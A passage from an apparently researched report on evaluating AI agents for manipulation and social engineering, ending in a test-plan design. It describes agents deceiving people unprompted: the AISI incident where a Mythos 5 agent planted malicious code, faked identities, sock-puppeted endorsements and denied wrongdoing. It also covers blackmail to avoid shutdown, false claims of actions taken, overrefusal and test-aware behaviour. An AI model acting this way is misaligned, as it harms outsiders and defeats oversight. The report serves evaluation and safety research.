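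OpenDeception, which Akbulut and colleagues list among existing benchmarks, similarly uses simulated conversations between agents to evaluate deception. OpenAI's older MakeMePay test also had a model playing a con artist try to get money from a model playing the target. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, so the company has no reason under that framework to run this kind of test.

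### Whether the judge can be trusted

In Google DeepMind's study, a language model counted the manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues checked this judge on 499 model replies from 271 conversations. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels for these replies, and experts and the researchers added more. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real.

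The judge did much worse on hard cases, which the researchers drew from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge agreed with them only 57.3% of the time. Experts then reviewed a small number of these replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and their agreement with the untrained labellers was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more consistent than laypeople, but 0.15 is still close to chance. Borderline replies may have no reliable answer for a judge to match.

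How the judge treats borderline replies can change a model's score considerably. If 10% of the model's replies are clearly manipulative and another 10% are borderline, its measured propensity could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. Evaluators also can't use the hard cases to find manipulation that the judge misses altogether, because an earlier judge had flagged all of them. The published accuracy figures combine all eight cues, so they don't show whether the judge is better at spotting false urgency than social pressure.

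Large differences are more trustworthy. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which the model only had to help the user reach a decision, and the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies. False alarms on such replies therefore can't exceed 1.9%. Forceful but honest arguments may trigger more false alarms, though probably not enough to explain the gap between explicit and non-explicit steering.

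### Which tactics are hard to label

Urgency should be easier to label than authority or rapport, because a deadline usually fits in one sentence. Rapport builds over many turns, and a friendly remark may just be polite. Whether an appeal to authority is deceptive depends on who the speaker really is, which the transcript may not show.

No study described here compares all three, but the evidence on authority is less discouraging than this reasoning suggests. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user disagrees with them. An automated judge and a human expert agreed most on how a reply positioned the model's authority and on its social strategy, and least on what happened to the disputed claim. There, the judge agreed with the expert about as well as a second expert did (0.52 and 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance), so the category was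 probably unclear. But these judges were labelling the tone a model took, which is visible in its reply, and didn't have to work out whether someone claiming to be from the bank was lying.

There is stronger evidence that rapport is hard to judge. Kumarage and colleagues tested automated detectors on their simulated conversations. The detectors did worst on partly successful attacks, in which the attacker had built trust without openly asking for anything sensitive. Failed attacks were easier to spot because the attacker kept repeating the request. A judge that relies on suspicious requests will therefore miss an agent that spends a week on friendly chat.

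Automated judges also recognise some of the cues that DeepMind counted better than others. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda techniques in articles, automated detectors agreed well with people on emotionally loaded language (a kappa of 0.70 to 0.75) and moderately on appeals to fear (0.45 to 0.52). Agreement on attempts to create doubt was lower, at 0.03 to 0.37. Fear and doubt make up three of DeepMind's eight cues, so a judge with good average agreement across the cues could still perform poorly on some of them.

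People find these labels difficult too. Agreement among the five students who labelled dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) was only 0.43. The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to identify but had trouble with denial and feigned innocence, perhaps because a reader can't recognise feigned innocence without knowing what the speaker did.

Splitting tactics into finer categories doesn't necessarily make them easier to judge. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) had language models sort messages from conversations about charity into 41 strategies. The models agreed fairly well on whether a message was persuading at all (0.66 to 0.75) and disagreed most on the finest distinctions. A narrow question is easier only when the transcript or the test design contains the answer, for example when the designer knows that a deadline is false.

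Another option is to use several judges and count a tactic only when all of them report it, as in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). This reduces false alarms, but the judge models in that study agreed with each other less than people did, particularly on subjective categories. The rule therefore removes more of the subtle tactics than the obvious ones, which would make a subtly manipulative model look less manipulative than it is.

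### Whether the target behaves like a person

DeepMind's study allows a direct comparison between simulated and real targets, because Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with a language model playing the participant. They gave the model one of four personas, each combining high or low knowledge of the topic with high or low resistance to the AI's suggestions.

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated people |
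|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Explicit steering led to more manipulation in the simulation, as it did with real people, and the ratio between the two conditions was similar (2.9, compared with 3.4 for real people). But both rates were more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently. They also note that they could instruct the model to act more adversarially because no real people were in the conversation, which may explain part of the gap.

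This comparison covers only what the agent does. Predicting outcomes also requires simulated targets that give in as often as people would, and the best evidence on that comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more like one another than the people did. They were also more cooperative, volunteering more information at the start and pushing back less when something went wrong. If simulated users behaved the same way with a scammer, a simulation would exaggerate the danger.

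A different prompt or model could produce the opposite error, as may have happened with Yuan and colleagues' wary targets. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also poorer substitutes for some groups, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An evaluator therefore can't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

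*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) had people talk with GPT-5 about a debatable claim and rate their agreement after every message. About half barely changed their ratings. The others shifted a lot early on and then moved part of the way back. Ordinary simulated targets did not reproduce these patterns. A language model that rated how human each conversation seemed gave the simulated targets 64.7 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real people.

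The researchers then built a target that keeps a numerical record of its beliefs. It splits each message into separate arguments and uses them to adjust its belief in the claim and in a few related ones before replying. This target scored 81.3, but a simulation can't be more human than people are, so the score also shows that the judge is imprecise. Even a naive persuader convinced the ordinary target but not the new one, and the choice of target changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. So far, the new target covers debate topics such as whether social media makes people stupid, so nobody knows whether the method would work for a password request.

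Simulated targets also lack some of the choices people have. The volunteers in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, which suggests that they preferred talking to it. A simulated target answers every message because it is programmed to. It can't lose interest or start looking forward to the next conversation.

Experiments on people are also an imperfect standard. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which presents a system for detecting scams, considered experiments with real scam calls unethical, so it told participants that the conversation might be fraudulent. The warning made people more suspicious from the start, but their suspicion still fell during the first three stages of the scam and rose sharply in the fourth. An evaluator could check whether a simulated target's suspicion changes in a similar way. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026)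 describes another inexpensive check, which is to show models arguments that people have already read and see whether the same ones persuade both.

None of these studies had the same agent make the same fraudulent request to both people and simulated targets. That would be the most direct way to measure how much simulated targets' compliance differs from people's.

### When the target really is an AI

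Some AI agents can now make payments and read private files for their users, so attackers have a reason to deceive the agent instead of the person. In tests of this threat, a model playing the target does not stand in for a person, because the real target is also a model.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. Each model managed a fictional user's accounts across more than 30 simulated apps, while GPT-5.4, playing an attacker, sent it messages under a false identity. Half of the 320 tasks were in Chinese and half in English. An attack counted as successful if, according to the logs of its tool use, the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The largest loss in one conversation was more than ¥40,000 in simulated money.

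Checking the logs catches false claims that a judge reading only the conversation could easily believe. Agents often said they had done something, such as calling the police, without using any tool. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to GLM-5, successful attacks fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but these false claims rose from 187 to 221. An agent can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing legitimate requests along with harmful ones. GPT-5.4, which did well on the Chinese tasks, refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test.

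The study also shows a limit to generating tests automatically from a taxonomy. People spent about an hour designing each task, and their tasks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time. When the researchers had models write the tasks from only the type of situation and the level of difficulty, the best set succeeded 31.3% of the time. The model-written attackers asked for implausible sums and referred to details that weren't in the user's profile. An evaluator could cover all 480 combinations this way and still have tests too weak to reveal much.

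SEA's attackers combined several tactics, so its results can't show which ones worked. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) isolated two of them. An agent first agreed to help prepare a document, and another agent later asked it to publish the document without the user's approval. In half of the cases, the second agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. This appeal to commitment raised the share of agents that tried to publish from 43.3% (26 of 60) to 96.7% (58 of 60).

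Claims of authority had no measured effect, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one. In one comparison, every agent tried to publish without approval, whether or not the other agent claimed authority. In another, no agent marked an unsupported fact as verified, with or without such a claim.

A follow-up, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested something close to social proof. Agents accepted unsupported claims 78.3% of the time when several publishers seemed to agree and 75.0% of the time with only one publisher, but this difference is not reliable. Both studies used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, so larger models may respond differently.

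Boots also cites a 2026 finding by Meincke and colleagues that influence principles such as authority and commitment can make models more likely to comply with objectionable requests. But similar principles can affect models and people differently. In Wright and colleagues' phishing experiment, social proof made students more likely to comply and consistency did not. Boots found roughly the reverse. The settings differ too much for a firm conclusion. For example, the agents had made an agreement, while the phishing emails referred to promises the students had never made. Still, someone who used Qwen3-4B to decide which tactics to test on people might have dropped social proof.

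### Finding behaviours, ranking models and estimating harm

Simulation is most useful for finding out what an agent can do. If an agent poses as a bank official in one simulated conversation out of 1,000, the evaluator has found a problem, whether or not a real customer would have believed it. Finding no problems is weaker evidence, because a cooperative simulated target may never give the agent a reason to lie.

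Simulations can also rank models by how often they manipulate, if every model faces the same targets, judge and number of turns. Rankings by success rate are less reliable. On SEA's Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-5.4 than against Gemini-3.1 (18.1% versus 52.5%), but on the English tasks they succeeded slightly more often (43.1% versus 38.8%). Small gaps are even less reliable. GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 were two tasks apart out of 160, and when He and colleagues ran small groups of tasks three times, the success rate had an average standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. An evaluator can repeat the tests with a different model as the target and rely only on the differences that remain.

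Estimating harm requires knowing how simulated and real targets compare on the same attack. Suppose a scam succeeds in 5% of simulated conversations. A million attempts on real people would produce 25,000 victims if people are half as easy to deceive as the simulated targets, and 500,000 if they are ten times as easy. The higher figure is plausible, since between 33% and 77% of the people playing secretaries in the phone experiment gave an AI caller the information it was trying to obtain.

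## Whether an agent will deceive people without being told to

Researchers told the models in these simulations to play scammers. Security taxonomies also start with someone who wants an attack. In the first phase of Mouton and colleagues' framework, for example, the attacker chooses a goal and a target. But an AI agent might begin with an ordinary task and turn to deception only when a person gets in its way. Tests in which researchers tell an agent to deceive can't show how likely this is.

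### An attack that nobody asked for

AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In July 2026, it ran two of these challenges 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the real internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

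AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge but had not told them to deceive anyone. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, AISI gave the agents the wrong prompt, which led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits.

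In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the challenge. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then tried to get the project's maintainer to approve it. It created accounts in invented names, used one to endorse the change it had submitted from another, and emailed two developers under false identities.

A student in Texas who had no connection to the test noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, edited the code to look harmless, and used its second account to claim it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that the second would seem independent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*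 reports that the student began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts disagreed with him. He tested the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI thinks the agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task. The challenge was hard, the agent kept looking for a solution, and some of the approaches it found involved lying. The wrong prompt may have contributed, but AISI doesn't think it fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that the agents in incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed attacked computer systems and did not try to deceive people.

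### Classifying the incident

The security taxonomies describe much of what the agent did:

| Part of the attack | In the incident |
|---|---|
| Technique | Pretexting, using invented identities, and spear phishing |
| Tactic | Mainly social proof, using fake endorsements |
| Medium | Public comments, email and file transfers |
| Immediate goal | Approval of a code change |
| Final goal | The data that AISI had asked the agent to retrieve |
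| Targets | The maintainer, another developer and AI coding tools |

An evaluator who sorted tests by the tactics on Cialdini's list could classify the endorsements as social proof. Google DeepMind's eight manipulative cues would at best cover the social pressure and would not cover the false identities.

Describing the whole attack captures more of the incident. In the final phase of Mouton and colleagues' model, the attacker calms the target, which roughly fits the agent's attempt to make its earlier activity look innocent. However, the model would split the incident into several attacks, one for each medium and target, and this would hide how the agent used its second account to discredit the student's warning.

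The taxonomies don't record the agent's instructions, so they would give its attack the same labels as an identical attack by a criminal. An evaluator who wants to know when a model will deceive people has to consider this difference, although a maintainer can ignore it because the code is equally dangerous either way.

The larger problem for a test designer is that the maintainer wasn't part of the test. AISI was testing hacking, and its challenge included no person for the agent to influence. An evaluator who used a taxonomy only to design persuasion tests would have missed this incident, however many tactics and targets the taxonomy listed. So evaluators also need to look for social engineering in the transcripts of other tests, such as those for coding and hacking.

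### Three kinds of instructions

An evaluator can test a model under three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate:** the instructions tell the model to use manipulation, such as guilt or a false deadline. This tests whether it obeys.
- **Given a goal that manipulation would serve:** the model has to change someone's mind or get something from them, but chooses its own methods.
- **Given an ordinary task:** the instructions don't mention influencing anyone, but deceiving someone would make the task easier.

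The first two conditions correspond to Akbulut and colleagues' explicit and non-explicit steering. A model that refuses every order to manipulate could still manipulate under the second condition, where Gemini 3 Pro had only a goal and manipulated in 8.8% of its replies. AISI's incident belongs to the third condition.

### Willingness to persuade people of harmful things

Most evaluations of willingness give the model an explicit goal of persuading someone. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for mass murder. A second model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, whether or not it worked.

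GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics. When the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts, it refused every time. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the model was safe on these topics. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user on about 30% of the topics, while several other models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, almost always refused.

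The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample that excluded outright refusals. With other judges and a different simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate was between 56% and 74%, so the main finding doesn't depend on one judge. But the test also counts honest arguments as attempts, so it shows which causes a model will argue for but little about whether it would use deception to do so.

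### Refusing a task and choosing clean methods

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, which tests whether models accept unethical goals and whether they use unethical methods. The test gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams. If a model accepted a task, a judge scored its use of each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

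A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will pursue a goal it accepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, more than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. This comparison is imperfect because each model accepted a different set of tasks. Better evidence comes from a set of 100 ethically neutral tasks, which gave models little reason to refuse. Claude scored 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals on these tasks, compared with 0.47 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers told the models about the target's vulnerabilities, the scores rose to 1.77 for Claude and 1.07 for Llama.

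The researchers also put GPT-4o under pressure on neutral tasks, for example with a deadline or a penalty for failure. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.29. If every tactic was either clearly present or absent, it used about 2.2 of the 15 tactics per conversation, up from about 1.8. The increase was 45% against targets who avoided conflict, but there was none against anxious ones. This fits AISI's suspicion that difficult tasks encourage agents to break rules, but the support is weak because the models were much older and the targets were simulated.

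More recent results come from agents with longer tasks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. The case had already appeared in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Price-fixing isn't necessarily deception, but the model used a method it had condemned to pursue an ordinary business goal. In 2025, Anthropic described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. A test limited to lies would have missed this because blackmail is a form of coercion.

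AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) comes closest to the third condition. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it simulated hacking challenges without telling it to attack outsiders. It attacked them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and its methods included fake identities. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model or one developer.

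### How often it happens

One incident shows that an agent can deceive people without being told to, but it doesn't show how often this happens. AISI makes the same point about its own findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, but this isn't a rate of deception because many of those actions didn't involve deceiving anyone. In four runs, for example, agents made their hacking tools reachable from the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind.

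If only the most serious run counts as deceiving people, the rate is 1 in 43, or 2.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 12%. At a true rate of 2.3%, an evaluator would need about 130 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Any rate from these runs would apply only to hacking challenges with the filters off.

Anthropic's search of its own records suggests that serious incidents are rare. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found four incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems. It found no others as severe. However, it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that lied to someone in an ordinary chat.

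Simulations produce much higher rates because evaluators design them to elicit misbehavior. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Like other simulated results, these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would act this way in real use.

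A single incident is enough reason to include ordinary tasks in a test plan. Deciding what share of the tests should use them requires better evidence on how often the deception occurs and how much damage it could do.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may look safer or more dangerous than it is. It may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or deceive people because it thinks they aren't real. During AISI's incident, the agent at one point reasoned that GitHub, the website it was using, was probably real, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

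*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point where it was about to submit the malicious change, with a simulator in place of the internet, and edited its summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. Asking a model whether an action is wrong therefore cannot replace observing what it does.

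A clear prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Evaluators should therefore test ordinary tasks with and without a rule against deceiving outsiders, since a model that needs the rule to behave well depends on its operator remembering to include it.

These experiments were simulations too, so Mythos 5 may have doubted the added evidence. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised simulations too often. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

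Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent deceives someone in 4 of 100 runs, and its reasoning mentions a possible test in 60 runs, none of them deceptive. The overall rate of deception is 4%, but the rate in the 40 runs without stated suspicion is 10%. An evaluator should report both figures, although even the second could be too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without saying so.

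## Building a test plan from the taxonomies

An evaluator could combine the three views to test a new conversational agent. They would take situations from the security taxonomies, label what the agent says using Google DeepMind's manipulative cues, and measure its effect through experiments on people. The plan below is an illustration that nobody has run. A real plan would depend on what the agent can do and who will use it.

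### Matching the tactics to the cues

The evaluator first has to check that the labels can detect the tactics under test, because the five merged tactics and the eight cues weren't designed to fit together. This table compares the tactics with the full cue definitions in Akbulut and colleagues' appendix and with El-Sayed and colleagues' wider map of mechanisms.

| Merged tactic | Matching cue | Nearest entries in the wider map |
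|---|---|---|
| Authority | None | False authority; misrepresented identity |
| Social proof | Social conformity pressure | Social conformity pressure |
| Liking, similarity and deception | None | Flattery; shared interests; mirroring; misrepresented identity |
| Commitment, reciprocation and consistency | None, though guilt overlaps | None |
| Distraction | False urgency or scarcity; partly fear and false promises | Fearmongering; illusions of reward |
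| No direct counterpart | Othering and maligning | Othering; scapegoating |
| No direct counterpart | Doubt in the environment; doubt in perception | Gaslighting (for perception) |

Urgency is the closest match, but the cue is defined more broadly than its name, "false urgency", suggests. It covers any pressure that stresses limited time or supply, so a judge who applied the definition literally could count a real deadline. The evaluator can prevent this by telling the judge which deadlines are real.

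Social proof and the social conformity pressure cue match less closely than their names suggest. The cue requires pressure to follow the norms of a person or group. An agent that falsely mentions in passing that two colleagues have approved a payment is using social proof but may not be applying pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also includes statements about what most other people do, so it would fit social proof better.

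Guilt overlaps with reciprocity because its definition includes making people feel that doing nothing would be wrong. A reproachful reminder of a favour would count as guilt, but a friendly one probably wouldn't. Othering is distantly related to the common enemy in Gragg's deceptive relationships. Induced doubt has no equivalent in the security lists, although it can help an attacker, as the student's wavering in the AISI incident showed.

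Three of the five tactics therefore have no cue of their own. An agent could pose as a bank official, befriend the user and ask them to return a favour without triggering any of the eight cues. The evaluator needs at least three more labels, and the wider map supplies only some of the wording. Its entry for false authority covers models that state false information confidently, so posing as a bank official fits better under misrepresented identity. The evaluator would have to define commitment and reciprocity from Cialdini's descriptions. They would also need to check the judge's accuracy on the new labels, since Akbulut and colleagues tested it only on the original eight.

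### The grid

The next step is to list the situations. The values for communication, goal and target come from Mouton and colleagues, and the two steering conditions from the DeepMind study.

| Part of the test | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The five merged tactics | 5 |
| Communication | Two-way, one-way, indirect | 3 |
| Goal | Financial gain, unauthorised access, disruption of a service | 3 |
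| Target | An individual, an organisation | 2 |
| Steering | Explicit, non-explicit | 2 |

Choosing one value from each row gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations, or cells. In one cell, for example, an agent with explicit instructions to use authority tries to get access from an individual in a two-way conversation.

Under explicit steering, the evaluator tells the agent to use the cell's tactic. Under non-explicit steering, the evaluator can only create a situation where the tactic would help and see whether the agent uses it. For example, an "authority" cell could use a conversation in which the other person would defer to a manager, but the agent might flatter the person instead. The evaluator should file the result under the original cell and record separately which tactics the agent used.

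Mouton and colleagues' definitions allow every tactic and goal with every form of communication, so they don't rule out any cells, but the agent's abilities may rule out some. For example, an assistant that can only chat with its user can't leave a file for a stranger to find, so the evaluator would drop indirect communication, leaving 120 cells. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a similar example from software, in which only 34 of 36 possible combinations are valid.

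The grid also leaves out the story, the medium, the agent's memory and its tools. Adding these four, with only two values each, would bring the total to 2,880. If the evaluator holds them fixed instead, the results apply only to the chosen values.

### Testing every pair

Software testers face the same problem and often use pairwise testing, choosing a small set of tests that includes every pair of values. In the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe a router that fails only when it handles a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. A pairwise set would include that combination, so it would catch a fault that testers would miss if they tried the protocol only in light traffic and heavy traffic only with another protocol.

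The grid contains 87 different pairs, such as "authority and one-way" or "access and organisation". Each cell includes ten of them. A pairwise set needs at least 15 cells, because each of the five tactics has to appear with each of the three forms of communication, and a cell can include only one of those 15 pairs. With a careful arrangement, the same 15 cells also include the other 72 pairs. The first six could be:

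| Cell | Tactic | Communication | Goal | Target | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority | Two-way | Financial gain | Individual | Explicit |
| 2 | Authority | One-way | Access | Organisation | Non-explicit |
| 3 | Authority | Indirect | Disruption | Individual | Non-explicit |
| 4 | Social proof | Two-way | Access | Organisation | Non-explicit |
| 5 | Social proof | One-way | Disruption | Individual | Explicit |
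| 6 | Social proof | Indirect | Financial gain | Organisation | Explicit |

The other nine cells cover the remaining three tactics in the same way. Free software can generate such sets.

The pairwise set needs fewer cells but misses many combinations of three or more values. The grid has 245 combinations of three values, and a set of 15 cells that begins with these six can include 138 of them, or 56%. It misses the combination in the call-centre case, which is authority, two-way communication and access. An evaluator who used only the pairwise set would skip one of the most familiar attacks in the security literature, so evaluators have to add known dangers by hand.

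How much this matters depends on how many features have to coincide to cause a failure. In a NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. In other software, more of the failures required larger combinations, and they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values when testers need strong assurance. In a grid with only five features, covering every combination of four would take at least 90 cells, half of the total.

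These figures describe conventional software, which usually fails every time the triggering values occur. Agents are less consistent, and the evidence from AI models is less encouraging. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about images while degrading the image, the question or both, for example by blurring a photograph and adding typing errors. There were 400 ways to combine image damage with question damage. On questions that had passed under each type of damage separately, two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. But the failures were spread across many questions, so 26% to 29% of the questions failed under at least one combination.

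Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. Pairwise sets found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the most severe damage found 65% to 68%, and prioritizing combinations where other models had failed found about 80%. Answering questions about blurred photographs is very different from deceiving people, so these percentages won't apply to persuasive agents. But the results suggest that an evaluator with records from earlier agents should use them to choose cells, and that pairwise testing makes most sense without such records.

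### How many people each cell needs

Simulated conversations are cheap enough to run in every cell, but experiments on people are not. To find out whether an agent in one cell gets more people to comply than a control agent does, the evaluator compares two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂. With p̄ as their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

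The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

At the German university, the click rates were 3.9% for generic emails and 10.0% for AI-personalised emails. With these rates, which average 6.95%, the formula gives 272 people per group. Filling all 180 cells would require 48,960 people (180 × 272), while filling the 15 pairwise cells would require 4,080.

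Neither total includes control groups. A fair control is an honest agent that makes the same kind of request through the same form of communication to the same kind of target. In the full grid, ten cells can share each control group, so 18 groups would be enough, adding 4,896 people. In the pairwise set above, no two cells have the same form of communication, goal and target, so each needs its own control group, which doubles the total to 8,160 people.

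Several other things push the number up:

- **Smaller effects.** Among the German employees whom the researchers assigned at random, the rates were 5.9% and 10.4%. Detecting that difference takes about 580 people per group, more than twice as many.
- **Repeated comparisons.** With 15 comparisons at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Dividing the 5% by 15 corrects for this but raises the 272 to about 495, or 14,850 people including controls.
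- **Organisations as targets.** When the target is an organisation, the agent can choose whom to approach, so the evaluator needs a group of participants to play its staff. The 272 then counts groups, and with three people in each, a single cell takes 816 participants.

Comparing one tactic with another takes far more people than comparing a tactic with a control. In Wright and colleagues' phishing experiment, the susceptibility rates for scarcity and liking were 9.1% and 10.3%. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 9,550 people per group. Comparing all five tactics at that precision in a single situation would take 47,750 people, almost as many as testing every cell in the grid against a control.

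An evaluator with 48,960 participants could pool the cells. Each tactic appears in 36 cells, so it would have 9,792 people, enough to detect a gap of 1.2 percentage points in the average across all situations. But that average would weight a bulk message and a long conversation equally, and it could hide the fact that a tactic works very well in one and badly in the other. Pooling the pairwise set is worse, because each tactic appears in only three cells, and their targets and instructions differ from those used for the other tactics.

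A few hundred people per group can therefore show that an agent has a substantial effect, but most evaluators can't rank tactics with similar effects. Few decisions depend on the ranking anyway. A developer who learns that flattery and false deadlines each double the rate at which people give up a secret code has reason to fix both, even if one works slightly better.

### An order of work

The evaluator could start by simulating all 180 cells. Running 100 conversations in each would take 18,000 conversations, slightly fewer than Yuan and colleagues ran in their study of scams. If an agent uses a tactic in 3% of conversations in some cell, 100 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Those runs should use several stories, since 100 versions of the same invoice would provide little evidence about other requests.

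The grid doesn't cover the third kind of instruction, an ordinary task in which nobody has asked the agent to influence anyone. Adding it as a third steering condition would give 270 cells, although a pairwise set could still have 15. Searching the transcripts of the developer's other tests may be simpler.

The simulation results then help the evaluator choose a few cells to test with people. Six would be reasonable: three in which the agent manipulated most often, two in which success would do the most damage, and one in which the agent seemed harmless, as a check on the simulation. If people comply much more often in that last cell than in its control group, the simulated target was probably too wary, and the evaluator should distrust the other reassuring results. With 272 people per group and a separate control group for each cell, the six tests need 3,264 people, or about 5,040 after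 correcting for six comparisons.

When a cell shows a clear effect, the evaluator can look for the cause by testing its neighbours, the ten cells that differ from it in only one value. Testing people on all ten would be expensive, but the evaluator can simulate them first, then test people on only the one or two that matter most to the developer. For instance, if the agent succeeds by false authority in a two-way conversation, the most useful neighbour may be the same request in a one-way message, because comparing the two shows whether the conversation itself adds to the danger.

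Some tests will have to wait until the evaluator has more money or a better method. Software testers who can't run a full test set rank the tests by priority, and the evaluator can do the same before seeing any results. This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient cell later and claim there was no money to test it.

### Consent, debriefing and publication

Tests on people need a design that an ethics board will accept. An internal review board chaired by independent academics oversaw the DeepMind study. After the experiment, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had happened, then had to pass a quiz on it. The quiz is worth copying, because a person who skims the explanation may still believe what the agent said.

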